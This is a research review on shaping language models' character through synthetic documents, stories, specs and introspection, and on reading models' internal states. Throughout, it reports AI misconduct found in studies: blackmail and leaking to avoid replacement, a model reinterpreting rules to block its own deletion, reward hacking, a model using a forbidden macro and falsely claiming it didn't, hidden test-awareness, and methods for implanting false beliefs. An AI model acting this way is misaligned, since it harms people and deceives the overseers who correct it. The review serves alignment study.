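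Training on more documents reduced blackmail further. A varied collection of over 300 million tokens, including some stories, reduced the rate from over 60% to 25%, and it was still falling at 350 million tokens. A large collection with more emphasis on positive stories reduced it from 65% to 19%. After the documents, these models were trained on only a small set of general conversations, so almost all of the improvement came from texts that don't mention the test. But a model that blackmails someone in about a fifth of runs is still far from safe, and Anthropic's released models also depend on the advice data and reinforcement learning.

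### Stories that narrate an inner state

For part of the collection, Anthropic wrote about 12,000 stories, roughly 30 million tokens, in which an AI shows what the researchers call good "mental health". The AI sets healthy boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations. A narrator describes its inner life by giving its inner monologue or explaining how it processes an emotion. In many of the stories, the most dramatic event is a difficult conversation with a user.

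Suppose a user angrily tells an AI that its work is useless. A demonstration could show the AI replying politely and correcting its mistake. A story could also describe how the AI felt an urge to apologise excessively, recognised that one error didn't make all its work worthless, and went back to the problem. An AI desperate for approval might write the same polite reply, so only the narration distinguishes the two characters.

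The researchers expected this training to help for two reasons. First, narration can show why a character acts as it does. Second, a model's knowledge of characters comes largely from writing about people, in which someone who is calm under criticism tends to act well in other difficult situations too. If the model learns that the assistant is psychologically healthy in this sense, it may infer the assistant's other traits from what it knows about healthy people.

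The theory also fits the earlier finding that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation increased blackmail and steering it towards calm reduced it. But the stories train the model to predict descriptions of calm, which doesn't ensure that the activations associated with calm will be present when the model is under threat.

Adding the stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and other honeypot misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Anthropic remains unsure what produced the improvement. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the psychological content matters, but acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked. Their first experiment gives some support to this simpler explanation, because its 14 million tokens of stories helped although they weren't designed around psychological health. Some of the benefit could also come from the extra 30 million tokens,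 since larger collections worked better anyway.

A fairer test would compare two sets of stories with the same plots, actions and length, one that narrates the AI's inner states and one that replaces this narration with neutral description. If both sets reduced blackmail equally, developers would not need to write about an AI's emotions. Until someone runs such a test, the result supports training on stories about good AIs much more strongly than it supports describing their inner lives.

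### Later reinforcement learning

Training on documents happens early, so later stages could undo its effects, as assistant training largely did in the reward hacking experiment. Anthropic tested whether they would, using four versions of a small Claude model. One was trained only on general conversations and agent tasks. The other three were trained first on constitution documents. One of these then received the same general data, another received high-quality examples of avoiding harm, and the third received conversations about the model's values. Anthropic then trained all four with reinforcement learning designed to make them less harmful.

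According to Anthropic's shorter account of the study, the versions that began with better behaviour kept their lead throughout reinforcement learning, both in avoiding misbehaviour and in acting admirably. Combining the documents with reinforcement learning produced a better model than reinforcement learning alone would have. Scores on the honeypot tests also improved somewhat faster when the researchers made the training more varied by using a wider range of system prompts and adding descriptions of tools to conversations that didn't need them.

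This was a favourable test, because the reinforcement learning rewarded the same values as the documents. Anthropic doesn't claim that its methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. Khursheed and colleagues note that OpenAI found some effects of similar training disappeared after further training for capabilities. In their own experiment, where reinforcement learning rewarded harmful answers, character training slowed the change but didn't prevent it.

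In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a case in which documents made the outcome worse. They wanted to inoculate a model before training instead of during it. About 56,000 documents presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their systems, much as an inoculation prompt would. Llama 3.3 70B adopted this view, defending reward hacking in debates and judging its own hacks more favourably. The researchers then rewarded it for hacking programming tests that had no honest solution.

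Models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined misalignment measure, depending on the run. Models that learned to hack without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36, and those with an ordinary inoculation prompt scored about as low as models that had never learned to hack. So the documents changed the model's statements about reward hacking but didn't break the link between hacking and being a bad character, and may even have strengthened it.

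The same method worked when Jose and Stastny used it to create an association that the model didn't already have. After they trained the model on documents stating that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences, learning to reward hack made it reason that way about ethical questions. The researchers conclude that documents of this kind and quantity can form new associations but don't easily override old ones. Anthropic's results don't necessarily conflict with this, because its documents give the model a better character to imitate and don't present blackmail as harmless.

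Kutasov and colleagues list other limits. Their tests cover only certain scenarios, so a score of zero can't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere, such as the failures Anthropic later found in simulated workplaces. They worked mainly with small and medium-sized models, and although they saw improvements when they applied the methods to every released model from Opus 4.5 onwards, they have no systematic evidence about the effect of scale. Other developers may also get different results. Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b with documents, demonstrations and reinforcement learning based on their five-rule constitutions, and two of the three trained models took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original on the agentic misalignment test. This wasn't a close replication, because their constitutions were much shorter than Claude's and included an arbitrary preference for certain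 cheeses.

### Training on a model's own introspection

In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues had models write about themselves, whereas Anthropic's documents mostly describe Claude from the outside. Their method gives a model one of 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving and deliberately misaligned ones. They tried it on three small open models and published the code, data and trained models, making it the first open implementation of what companies call character training.

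Training begins with about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A stronger model reads these and answers a set of prompts in character, while the model in training answers the same prompts normally. Direct preference optimisation then trains that model to favour the in-character answers. The researchers call this stage distillation.

Next, the partly trained model produces 12,000 texts about its new character. It answers ten reflective prompts 1,000 times each, including a request for a long Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. A Llama model with a nonchalant character wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI", and two copies of a sarcastic model had a detailed discussion of watching paint dry. Fine-tuning on these texts completes the training. The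 researchers hope the texts add character details that the original statements left out.

To test whether the character had become the model's default, they had the original model answer a user's question in its usual style, then had the trained model respond to "Tell me more". A classifier predicted which of the 11 characters had written the response. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

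| Model | Distillation only | Distillation and introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The fully trained models also stayed in character more reliably than prompted ones when told to drop any role-play. Steering kept Llama and Gemma in character fairly reliably but worked poorly in Qwen, and it often produced exaggerated text. A judge model rated the trained models more coherent than the steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the model.

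Maiya and colleagues report almost no loss of general ability except with the misaligned character, whose instructions call for misleading advice. But Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to about 47.5 with both of the benevolent characters they tested, although its score on a test of common-sense reasoning rose by more than ten points.

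As with Anthropic's stories, it isn't clear that introspection caused the results. The second stage adds 12,000 in-character texts, and the researchers didn't compare them with the same number of in-character texts about something else. They name the amount, variety and source of the introspective data as things to investigate. The same model was also both the teacher and the judge of coherence, which could favour the trained models. Most of the characters are ways of speaking, such as sarcasm, and keeping one up when told to stop is much weaker evidence of a disposition than staying honest when nobody is checking.

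Training a model on its own description of itself can't correct a fault that the description omits. If distillation produced a model that was honest only under observation, the model might still describe itself as honest in its biography, and further training would reinforce that description. Anthropic's method compares every document with the constitution, which at least keeps the model's mistakes about itself out of the training data.

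First-person writing may nevertheless have an advantage. Minder and colleagues inserted short moral reflections, written in the voice of the future assistant, into about 10% of a model's pretraining documents. In small-scale tests, this made the finished model follow a constitution better, while third-person versions did little more than ordinary pretraining. A larger model, with three billion weights, chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often when the reflections appeared throughout pretraining than when they appeared only at the end. These models are much smaller than Claude, and the reflections average only 53 tokens, so the comparison doesn't show that Anthropic's third-person documents are a mistake. The benefit in the dilemmas also depended on later fine-tuning in the same voice as the reflections. After fine-tuning on ordinary assistant conversations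 instead, the model mostly failed to connect the assistant with the character in the reflections.

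## Using explanations to decide what later fine-tuning teaches

Developers who train a model on documents about its character still fine-tune it on demonstrations afterwards. Any set of demonstrations fits several dispositions, so demonstrations alone don't determine which one the model learns. To control this, developers using model spec midtraining first train the model on documents that explain the behaviour the demonstrations will show.

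### Why demonstrations don't settle the disposition

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 conversations in which an assistant refuses to cheat on a programming task. An honest assistant would refuse every time, but so would one that was merely wary of being caught, if each conversation contained some sign that a person would read the code. Both dispositions would therefore produce the same loss.

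Adding more demonstrations of the same kind doesn't help. We can treat fine-tuning, roughly, as an inference about whether disposition A or disposition B produced the demonstrations D. Bayes' rule then gives

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × P(D | A) / P(D | B)

If D is equally likely under both dispositions, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A model that starts out four times as likely to become wary as honest is still four times as likely after a million such demonstrations. Real training isn't exact Bayesian inference, but the formula shows why what the model learned earlier can matter so much.

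In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, the team wanted Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request was vague. Every example the team wrote was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". The examples were as consistent with "always ask" as with "ask when the request is vague".

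A model's motives are harder to tell apart than its habits. If a model learns that its grader rewards a certain programming style and then adopts that style, it may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that the user also wants that style. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) addresses this by training models on contrasting documents chosen to make the two motives lead to different behaviour.

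### The cheese experiment

A model spec is a document describing how a developer wants its model to behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had a language model write memos, reports, blog posts and other texts discussing such a spec. They trained models on these texts, then fine-tuned the models on demonstrations.

Their simplest experiment used conversations in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. The assistant could have these preferences because it values affordable things, because it values American things, or just because it likes those cheeses. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by American culture. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second, then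 fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.

Each model applied the explanation it was trained on to subjects that the conversations never mentioned. The affordability model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the America model took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents also had to present the preferences as a consequence of the value, since mentioning both in the same training data wasn't enough.

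The documents could have worked in two ways, though. They might have made the model more pro-American by themselves, or they might have changed what it learned from the cheese conversations. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, reran the experiment on six models and isolated the second effect. If T is a model's score for a value, the effect is

T(both) − T(demonstrations only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

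For example, suppose a model scores 0.50 without the documents or the demonstrations, 0.60 with only the documents, 0.52 with only the demonstrations, and 0.75 with both. Adding the separate gains of 0.10 and 0.02 to the 0.50 baseline gives 0.62, so the remaining 0.13 comes from the combination.

Of the twelve results, one for each of two values in six models, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. In Llama, the effect was 0.16 for America and −0.04 for affordability. Three models were more pro-American after the America documents alone than after both the documents and the cheese conversations. Baines and colleagues trained each model once and had to reconstruct some of the original materials, so individual results are uncertain. Still, the explanation evidently doesn't determine what every model learns from the demonstrations.

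### From conversations to agents

Li and colleagues then tried the method on agentic misalignment. In their version of the test, the model could prevent its replacement by leaking company information or endangering an employee.

The spec written for this experiment is about self-preservation. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement, and why a model that knows little about its situation shouldn't reason that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage equanimity towards the parts of the model's existence that won't last. The demonstrations were single exchanges with a user, without tools or long documents.

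For comparison, the researchers used the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method whose demonstrations include written reasoning about the spec. The table shows how often the models took harmful actions.

| Model | Before training | Demonstrations with reasoning | Documents, then demonstrations with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

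When Baines and colleagues tested the released models, they measured 3% for Qwen2.5 and 11% for Qwen3 in the last column, and nearly the same figures as before in the other two columns. The documents therefore had a very large effect on Qwen2.5, but the demonstrations had already produced most of the change in Qwen3.

The documents also reduced the need to train on written reasoning. In both models, training on the documents and then on demonstrations without reasoning worked better than training only on demonstrations with reasoning. This is useful to developers who want to keep a model's reasoning out of training so that they can still use it as a check on the model.

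The models' reasoning changed in line with the spec. Without the documents, the models often cited urgency or their own survival to justify harmful actions, whereas with the documents they acknowledged a bias towards self-preservation and accepted that they might be replaced. The models may have adopted the spec's outlook, or they may only have learned to write in its terms and to behave well in scenarios that call for those terms.

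The test is unfamiliar mainly in form. It replaces a short conversation with a long task involving tools, but the spec was written about the same temptation the test presents. The test is therefore good evidence that lessons from conversations can carry over to agents, but weaker evidence that they carry over to other temptations. Anthropic's test of its constitution documents was harder in this respect, because the constitution doesn't directly mention scenarios like these.

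What a model already knows about itself might also matter. A base model has no identity yet, so if it reads documents about an assistant's character, it can later take them as a description of itself. A finished assistant, if it is wary, might instead treat the documents as evidence of what its developer wants to see. Nobody has shown that this happens, but the possibility is a reason to introduce the explanation early.

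Google DeepMind's experience suggests the method is difficult to apply. Its team trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about a list of good traits, then on demonstrations of them. The demonstrations improved results on all four safety tests, and the documents improved most of them, often adding to the effect of the demonstrations. But the team had already spent weeks on attempts in which training on documents brought no benefit and often severely damaged the model's abilities. It suspects two changes helped: starting from a pretrained model, and describing the traits more fully, including how to weigh them against each other and when not to follow them.

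### Fewer demonstrations, and a test that stops measuring

Li and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000, always after training on 41 million tokens of documents. Without the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times as many demonstrations to match the results of training on both. Qwen3 needed about 60 times as many when the demonstrations contained no reasoning and about 10 times as many when they did. These figures don't count the training on documents, so the saving matters most when good demonstrations are hard to produce.

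With close to the largest number of reasoning demonstrations tested, however, Qwen3 rarely misbehaved with or without the documents. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the documents might add little to intensive reasoning training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also reports that the effects of such documents tended to disappear after reasoning training.

If two models almost never misbehave on a test, the test can't show whether they are equally safe. Suppose one model would misbehave in 1 run in 100 and the other in 1 run in 10,000. In a test of 100 runs, the first has a 37% chance of never misbehaving and the second a 99% chance, so they could easily look identical. More runs would reveal the difference, but only in the scenarios the test covers.

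Such a score does put an upper limit on the likely rate of misbehaviour in the situations tested. If a model never misbehaves in 300 independent runs, for instance, its true rate there is probably below 1%. The limit doesn't apply to other situations, such as the simulated workplaces where Lynch and colleagues found frontier models misbehaving. Qwen3's results therefore don't show whether many reasoned demonstrations teach the same disposition as the documents or only enough to pass this test. Li and colleagues say finding out will require harder tests.

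### Rules, reasons and subrules

A developer who uses this method has to decide what to put in the spec. Anthropic mostly favours explaining values, because a model that understands a rule's purpose might apply it sensibly in a case the rule's author never considered. The opposing argument is that values are vague and more detailed rules would leave a model less room for error.

Li and colleagues compared these approaches using three specs built on the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one added the reasons behind them, and one divided them into many subrules. The last two were equally long, and the researchers used the same amount of training data for all three.

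Adding either reasons or subrules reduced misalignment. The researchers also counted cases of "policy misuse", in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

In one such case, a model treated its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action that a rule was supposed to prevent. A subrule about asking before deleting files wouldn't exclude that reading. But if the spec explains that irreversible actions are dangerous because they stop people from correcting mistakes, the explanation counts against that reading, because a model that blocks its own replacement also stops people from correcting a mistake.

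The two longer specs were the same length, so the extra text alone can't explain why adding reasons worked better. But the comparison covers only one set of rules and one kind of test. Judging misuse from a model's written reasoning could also miss cases where the model acted on an excuse it didn't write down.

Developers can combine values and rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a document that contains both, and Claude's constitution also includes some rules. The Decoder reports that concrete guidance worked better than general principles such as behaving like an ethical human.

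### Demonstrations that contradict the explanation

Real fine-tuning data contain mistakes, and some may favour a disposition the developer doesn't want. Baines and colleagues tested this with an invented job in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. Some documents described clerks who follow a charter, giving work to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year and using further rules to break ties. Others described clerks who choose the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion weights, on 8,192 assignments where both approaches lead to the same choice of crew.

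When the approaches later disagreed, the model with charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model with profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This repeats the cheese result in a larger model. When the researchers replaced 164 of the demonstrations (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive, those rates fell to 13% and 46%.

Bayes' rule helps explain why so few examples had such a large effect. Suppose a profit-seeking clerk picks the cheapest crew in 95% of these conflicts, and a charter-following clerk does so by mistake in 5%. Each conflicting example then multiplies the odds of profit-seeking by 19, so two multiply them by 361. The other 8,028 assignments leave the odds unchanged. All the evidence about motive in the demonstrations therefore came from the 2% that were conflicts, and 190 million tokens of documents didn't outweigh it.

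In conversation, the two models trained on charter documents were hard to tell apart. They knew the charter about equally well and endorsed it about equally often, although one of them usually ignored it. As the drawbacks of the charter's choice increased, the model trained without conflicting examples kept following the charter, while the other followed it less and less often.

The documents gave more protection in the agentic misalignment test. With the documents and no reversed demonstrations, Qwen2.5 misbehaved in 6% of runs. When Baines and colleagues reversed 2% of the demonstrations, it misbehaved in 31% of runs with the documents and 65% without them. When they reversed 20%, the rate with the documents reached 67%, about the same as before any training. Qwen3 returned to its original rate only when 80% of the demonstrations were reversed.

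A related method uses documents to limit what a model learns from bad demonstrations. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a word and trained a model with 120 billion weights on documents saying that AIs may behave unsafely when that word is present, but behave well otherwise. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, some of it written in German or in capital letters, with the word in every prompt. When later prompts left out the word, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained on the same prompts but not the documents. It also kept some of the harmless writing styles. However, the method was unreliable in models with 30 billion or 550 billion weights, and ordinary inoculation prompting reduced risky advice more than this method did.

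Explanations are also a weak substitute for demonstrations when a rule never comes up in fine-tuning. Two of the charter's seven rules for choosing a crew appeared in the documents but didn't affect the choice in any demonstration. With the documents, GLM-4.5-Air followed those two rules 53% of the time, up from 19%, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model followed them 37% of the time, up from 26%. Both models followed the demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without the documents. The gains on the other two rules shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those rules with general descriptions.

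## Whether a described state becomes an actual one

In the crew-assignment experiment by Baines and colleagues, one model endorsed the charter it had read about but usually didn't follow it. Stories about a calm AI could likewise teach a model to describe calm without changing how it responds to pressure. One test isn't enough to tell whether this has happened, because a description may change what a model says but not its internal states, or may change both without improving its behavior.

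### Four things a description might change

Suppose a developer trains a model on stories in which an AI stays calm under pressure, then asks it for code that adds up the numbers in a list, with a time limit too short for any honest solution to meet. Sofroniew and colleagues gave this task to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had not been trained on such stories. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then submitted a shortcut based on a mathematical property that all the tests shared, which passed the tests but didn't work in general. The reading for "desperate" started low, rose after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed.

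For the model trained on the stories, the developer could check four things.

| What might change | How to check it on the coding task |
|---|---|
| What the model can recite | Ask how the AI in the stories reacts to failed tests |
| What it says about itself | Ask how it reacts to failed tests |
| What its activations represent | Read the "calm" and "desperate" directions after each failure |
| What it does | See whether it reports that the limit is impossible or submits the shortcut |

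A model might recite the stories, call itself calm and still cheat while its reading for "desperate" is high. It might also cheat while the reading is low, because the shortcut looks like a good answer. Or it might report the problem honestly while the reading is high, much like Aristotle's continent person, who acts well despite wanting to do otherwise. That model would pass the behavioural test but might fail under stronger temptation.

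Training on stories about a calm character could plausibly affect the model's own state. Zare points out that the directions for the current speaker's emotions overlap with those taken from stories about other people, so the training could alter representations that the model also uses when it speaks for itself. The overlap also makes the result harder to measure, because a high reading for "calm" may reflect the state of a character the model is writing about.

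Anthropic tested recitation, self-description and behaviour in its work on constitution documents and stories, but reported no measurements of activations. Its results therefore can't show whether the stories made calm states more common.

### Claude's beliefs and the model's own

After training models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic asked them open-ended questions in two forms, "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and got different answers. The difference remained after later training that included high-quality conversations in line with the constitution, and it was still present in Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the model isn't fully attached to the Claude character.

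If that is right, part of what the model learned from the documents was facts about someone called Claude, much as it would from a biography. The wording of the question may also matter, because assistant training often makes models cautious about claiming opinions, and asking about "you" could trigger that caution where asking about "Claude" doesn't. Either way, a developer who asks only about Claude will get a misleading picture of how the model describes itself.

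Reinforcement learning also affected recitation and self-description differently, improving the models' factual recall of the constitution but not their scores on open-ended questions about alignment. Anthropic doesn't know why.

In Anthropic's models, however, better recall correlated with better open-ended answers and less blackmail. This doesn't show that learning the constitution caused the better behaviour, because the models were trained on different numbers of documents, and more documents could improve recall and reduce blackmail separately. A developer could test this by comparing models trained on the same number of documents to see whether those with better recall still behaved better.

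### How deeply documents implant a belief

Facts about the world are easier to study than traits, because an experimenter knows which claim the documents contained. Slocum and colleagues define the depth of a belief by three properties that reciting the claim doesn't demonstrate: whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it keeps the claim under challenge, and whether its activations represent the claim the same way they represent things it learned in ordinary training.

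Training on documents did well on the behavioural measures, as the smart oven example showed. The implanted beliefs also survived long reasoning. Qwen3-32B still gave 450 °F as the standard temperature for cakes after almost 1,000 tokens of thought. By contrast, an editing method that changes the weights for one fact at a time often implanted only one consequence of a claim.

The internal evidence is more mixed. Slocum and colleagues first used ordinary truth probes, which learn to separate true statements from false ones. The probes tended to classify the implanted falsehoods as true, but they did the same when the falsehood was only in the prompt. Models readily abandon prompted claims under pressure, so this result is weak evidence of deep belief.

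In a harder test, the researchers then implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the same model, trained new probes to tell the two groups apart, and tested them on implanted facts left out of their training. The probes identified most of the false facts but missed several of the most plausible ones, which were invented events from just before or after the model's training cutoff. So a model can use a claim and defend it in an argument while still encoding something that distinguishes it from true claims. That could be knowledge that the claim is false, or just a record of how badly the claim fits with everything else the model has learned.

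Training a model to hold a belief also seems to require many documents on that belief's subject. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model to accept whatever facts appear in a marked part of its prompt, using 200 to 500 documents for each training fact. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model gave up the beliefs more easily in long arguments than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact did.

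These methods would only partly work for a trait such as calm. A developer could test whether the model uses the description in unfamiliar tasks and keeps to it when challenged. A truth probe could also show that the model represents the statement "this assistant stays calm" as true, but the model could still represent desperation when a test fails.

### Whether suppressing emotion teaches concealment

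The steering experiments with "desperate" showed that a model's text can stay composed while its activations push it towards cheating. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore warn that if developers train a model not to express emotions, the underlying representations may remain and the model may learn to mask them. They regard masking as a form of learned deception that could spread to other matters. They would prefer models to express such states so that people can see them.

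The experiment supports part of this argument by showing that text and activations can diverge. But the researchers caused the divergence by adding a direction, and nobody had trained the model to hide it. They didn't test whether training against emotional language would produce the same divergence.

One reason for doubt is that the model may have no lasting emotion to hide. The directions mostly represent whichever emotion matters for the current or upcoming text. When Claude writes a story, they represent the character's emotions, and may go back to representing the assistant's when the story ends. The model can still look back at earlier parts of a conversation, so it could keep track of an emotion without holding it continuously. But if the readings depend largely on what the model is about to write, training it to write calmly might also weaken them. Assistant training did lower Sonnet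 4.5's readings for intense emotions such as "exasperated", while raising those for "gloomy" and "reflective". Training can therefore change the readings, but this result doesn't show whether the model was calmer or only about to write calmer text.

Another objection is that the directions may capture wording rather than the concept of an emotion. To prevent this, Anthropic had told the model that wrote the training stories not to use the emotion's name or its synonyms, but *World Properties without World Models* (2026) argues that this isn't enough. A story about a desperate man who faces arrest and has lost his job and his wife can leave out "desperate" and still contain many words that appear near it in ordinary text. The paper tried to identify emotions by averaging static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context, and this reproduced much of the evidence.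 Removing every text that contained an emotion word or synonym lowered the score by only about one point.

But word choice can't explain all of these results. Sofroniew and colleagues also varied a single number in otherwise identical messages, such as the dose of a painkiller a user had taken. As the dose became dangerous, the reading for "afraid" rose and the reading for "calm" fell. A simple average of word vectors would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Steering also changes the model's behavior, which we wouldn't expect if the readings reflected only vocabulary.

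In the coding task, too, a model trained on calm stories will probably write in calmer language, which could raise a "calm" reading even if nothing else had changed. It would be fairer to give the original and trained models the same transcript and compare their readings at the message that reports the failed test. The developer would also have to check that the direction still had the same meaning in the trained model.

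Another difficulty is that Anthropic's case for narrating a healthy inner life relies on a model generalising as a healthy person would. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) finds only partial support for calling Claude's representations functional emotions. It notes that Claude has consistent, distinct representations for each emotion, whereas the neural signatures of human emotions vary a great deal. This difference weakens the inference from how suppression affects people to how it would affect a model. The representations still affect behaviour, since combined steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised blackmail from 22% to 72%.

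As with penalties on a probe's score, concealment seems most likely when honest behaviour isn't rewarded. If a developer penalises outbursts during impossible coding tasks while the tests still reward cheating, the easiest change for the model is to keep cheating without the outbursts.

### Asking a model to rate its state

The easiest way to check whether a described state has become an actual one is to ask the model. Developers already do this in welfare assessments, where models rate their own sentiment on a numerical scale. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compared such ratings with probe readings in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion weights.

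Each model held 100 conversations of ten turns with a simulated user. At every turn, the researchers asked it to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They left the question and answer out of the conversation so that asking at one turn couldn't influence the next. They also trained a probe for each state and read it twice per turn, once over the response before the question and once at the start of the model's answer. To check the probes, they steered the models along them, and a judge model could usually tell which way the text had changed.

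The ratings were only weakly related to the probe readings taken before the question. Over ten turns, average ratings for happiness, interest and focus rose while the probe readings fell. Even where a rating and a probe were clearly related, the reading before the question explained an average of only 2.0% of the variation in the rating, compared with 13.6% for readings after it.

Asking the rating question changed what the researchers wanted to measure. It moved the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its level after an ordinary user message. A question about the length of the previous response, which doesn't mention feelings, moved the reading just as far.

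Steering along a probe shifted the corresponding rating in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state, so the ratings weren't arbitrary. But the rating was related more strongly to its own probe than to any other in only nine of the 32. Llama 3.1 8B's happiness rating, for instance, followed the probe for interest far more closely than the probe for happiness. Larger models were no better in this respect.

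The probes may measure the emotion a text expresses rather than a state behind it. The researchers also used only one wording per state and gave the models no chance to reason first. The stronger link after the question may also be partly an artefact, since the model is by then already computing the number it is about to give. The study tested no model as large as Claude, so it can't rule out that larger models give better self-reports.

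If a developer in the coding task asked "how desperate are you?" after a failed test, the model's rating would therefore mainly reflect its state after being asked. The developer could avoid this by reading the probe before asking the question. The rating would still be useful as a measure of what the model says about itself, but it can't establish more than that without other evidence.

### Turning activations into text

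A probe can only detect a concept that somebody thought to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that doesn't require anyone to specify the concept in advance. It consists of two networks, both copied from the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor receives only that description and produces an estimate of the original activation.

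If h is the activation and ĥ the reconstruction, training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between them. The researchers report the result as

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the description was no more useful than guessing the average every time. For a toy activation of (0.6, 0.8), an average of (0.8, 0.4) and a reconstruction of (0.7, 0.7), the squared distances are 0.02 and 0.2, so the score is 0.9.

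The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a closer reconstruction. The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable, and in early experiments some became garbled while the score went up. The researchers therefore first trained both networks on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from what it had learned. Scores were about 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and reached 0.6 to 0.8 after the full training. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the scores only slightly, so the two networks don't seem to rely on a hidden code.

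The tool can reveal things that a model's text omits. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite being told not to, and added a line of code stating that it hadn't. Descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, but its written output did not. In a version of the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail and didn't mention that the scenario might be a test, but a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

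Nobody can directly check what a model suspects, so the researchers looked at whether the descriptions changed when they should. They sampled 50 positions from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware of testing if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Aware transcripts were more common in tests than in real use. Their share rose when the researchers steered Opus 4.6 towards believing it was in a test, fell when they steered it away from that belief, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its text.

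The percentages show how many transcripts had at least one of 50 descriptions mention a test, not how strongly the model believes anything. Counting this way magnifies small errors. If a description mentions a test by mistake once in 1,000 times, about 5% of transcripts will count as aware. The researchers found a rate of 4% in a sample of ordinary coding sessions and treat it as background noise. The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less than the model openly expressed, because the 50 positions seldom included the relevant sentence.

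The descriptions often contain invented details. For a text about Korean history, one named a historical source that the text didn't mention. General themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur at several neighbouring positions. But the researchers could check only claims about the text, and errors about the model's state may follow a different pattern. The verbaliser might also infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain.

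One experiment comes close to testing whether a description becomes part of a model's working state. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share. Further training taught it to act on most of those biases and conceal its reasons. One bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. When the model wrote a recipe containing chocolate, a tool that describes activations sometimes referred to known reward model biases, and some of its descriptions named the Oxford study. The tool's training text contained nothing about the study, which suggests that knowledge from the documents was active in the model while it behaved as they described.

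The verbaliser began as a copy of the model that had read the documents, so it might mention the study without finding it in the activation. A verbaliser copied from a model trained on stories about calm might likewise be inclined to report calm, which would be a more serious problem. A developer could reduce this risk by making the verbaliser from a copy of the model saved before it read the stories. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their tools appear to work across different versions of the same model, although they didn't study this carefully.

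The tool writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so it can't be used to read every position during a large training run, only for spot checks. In the coding task, a developer could use probes throughout and generate descriptions only just after each failed test. The descriptions might reveal something other than desperation, such as a suspicion that the task is itself a test.

### Training models to report on themselves

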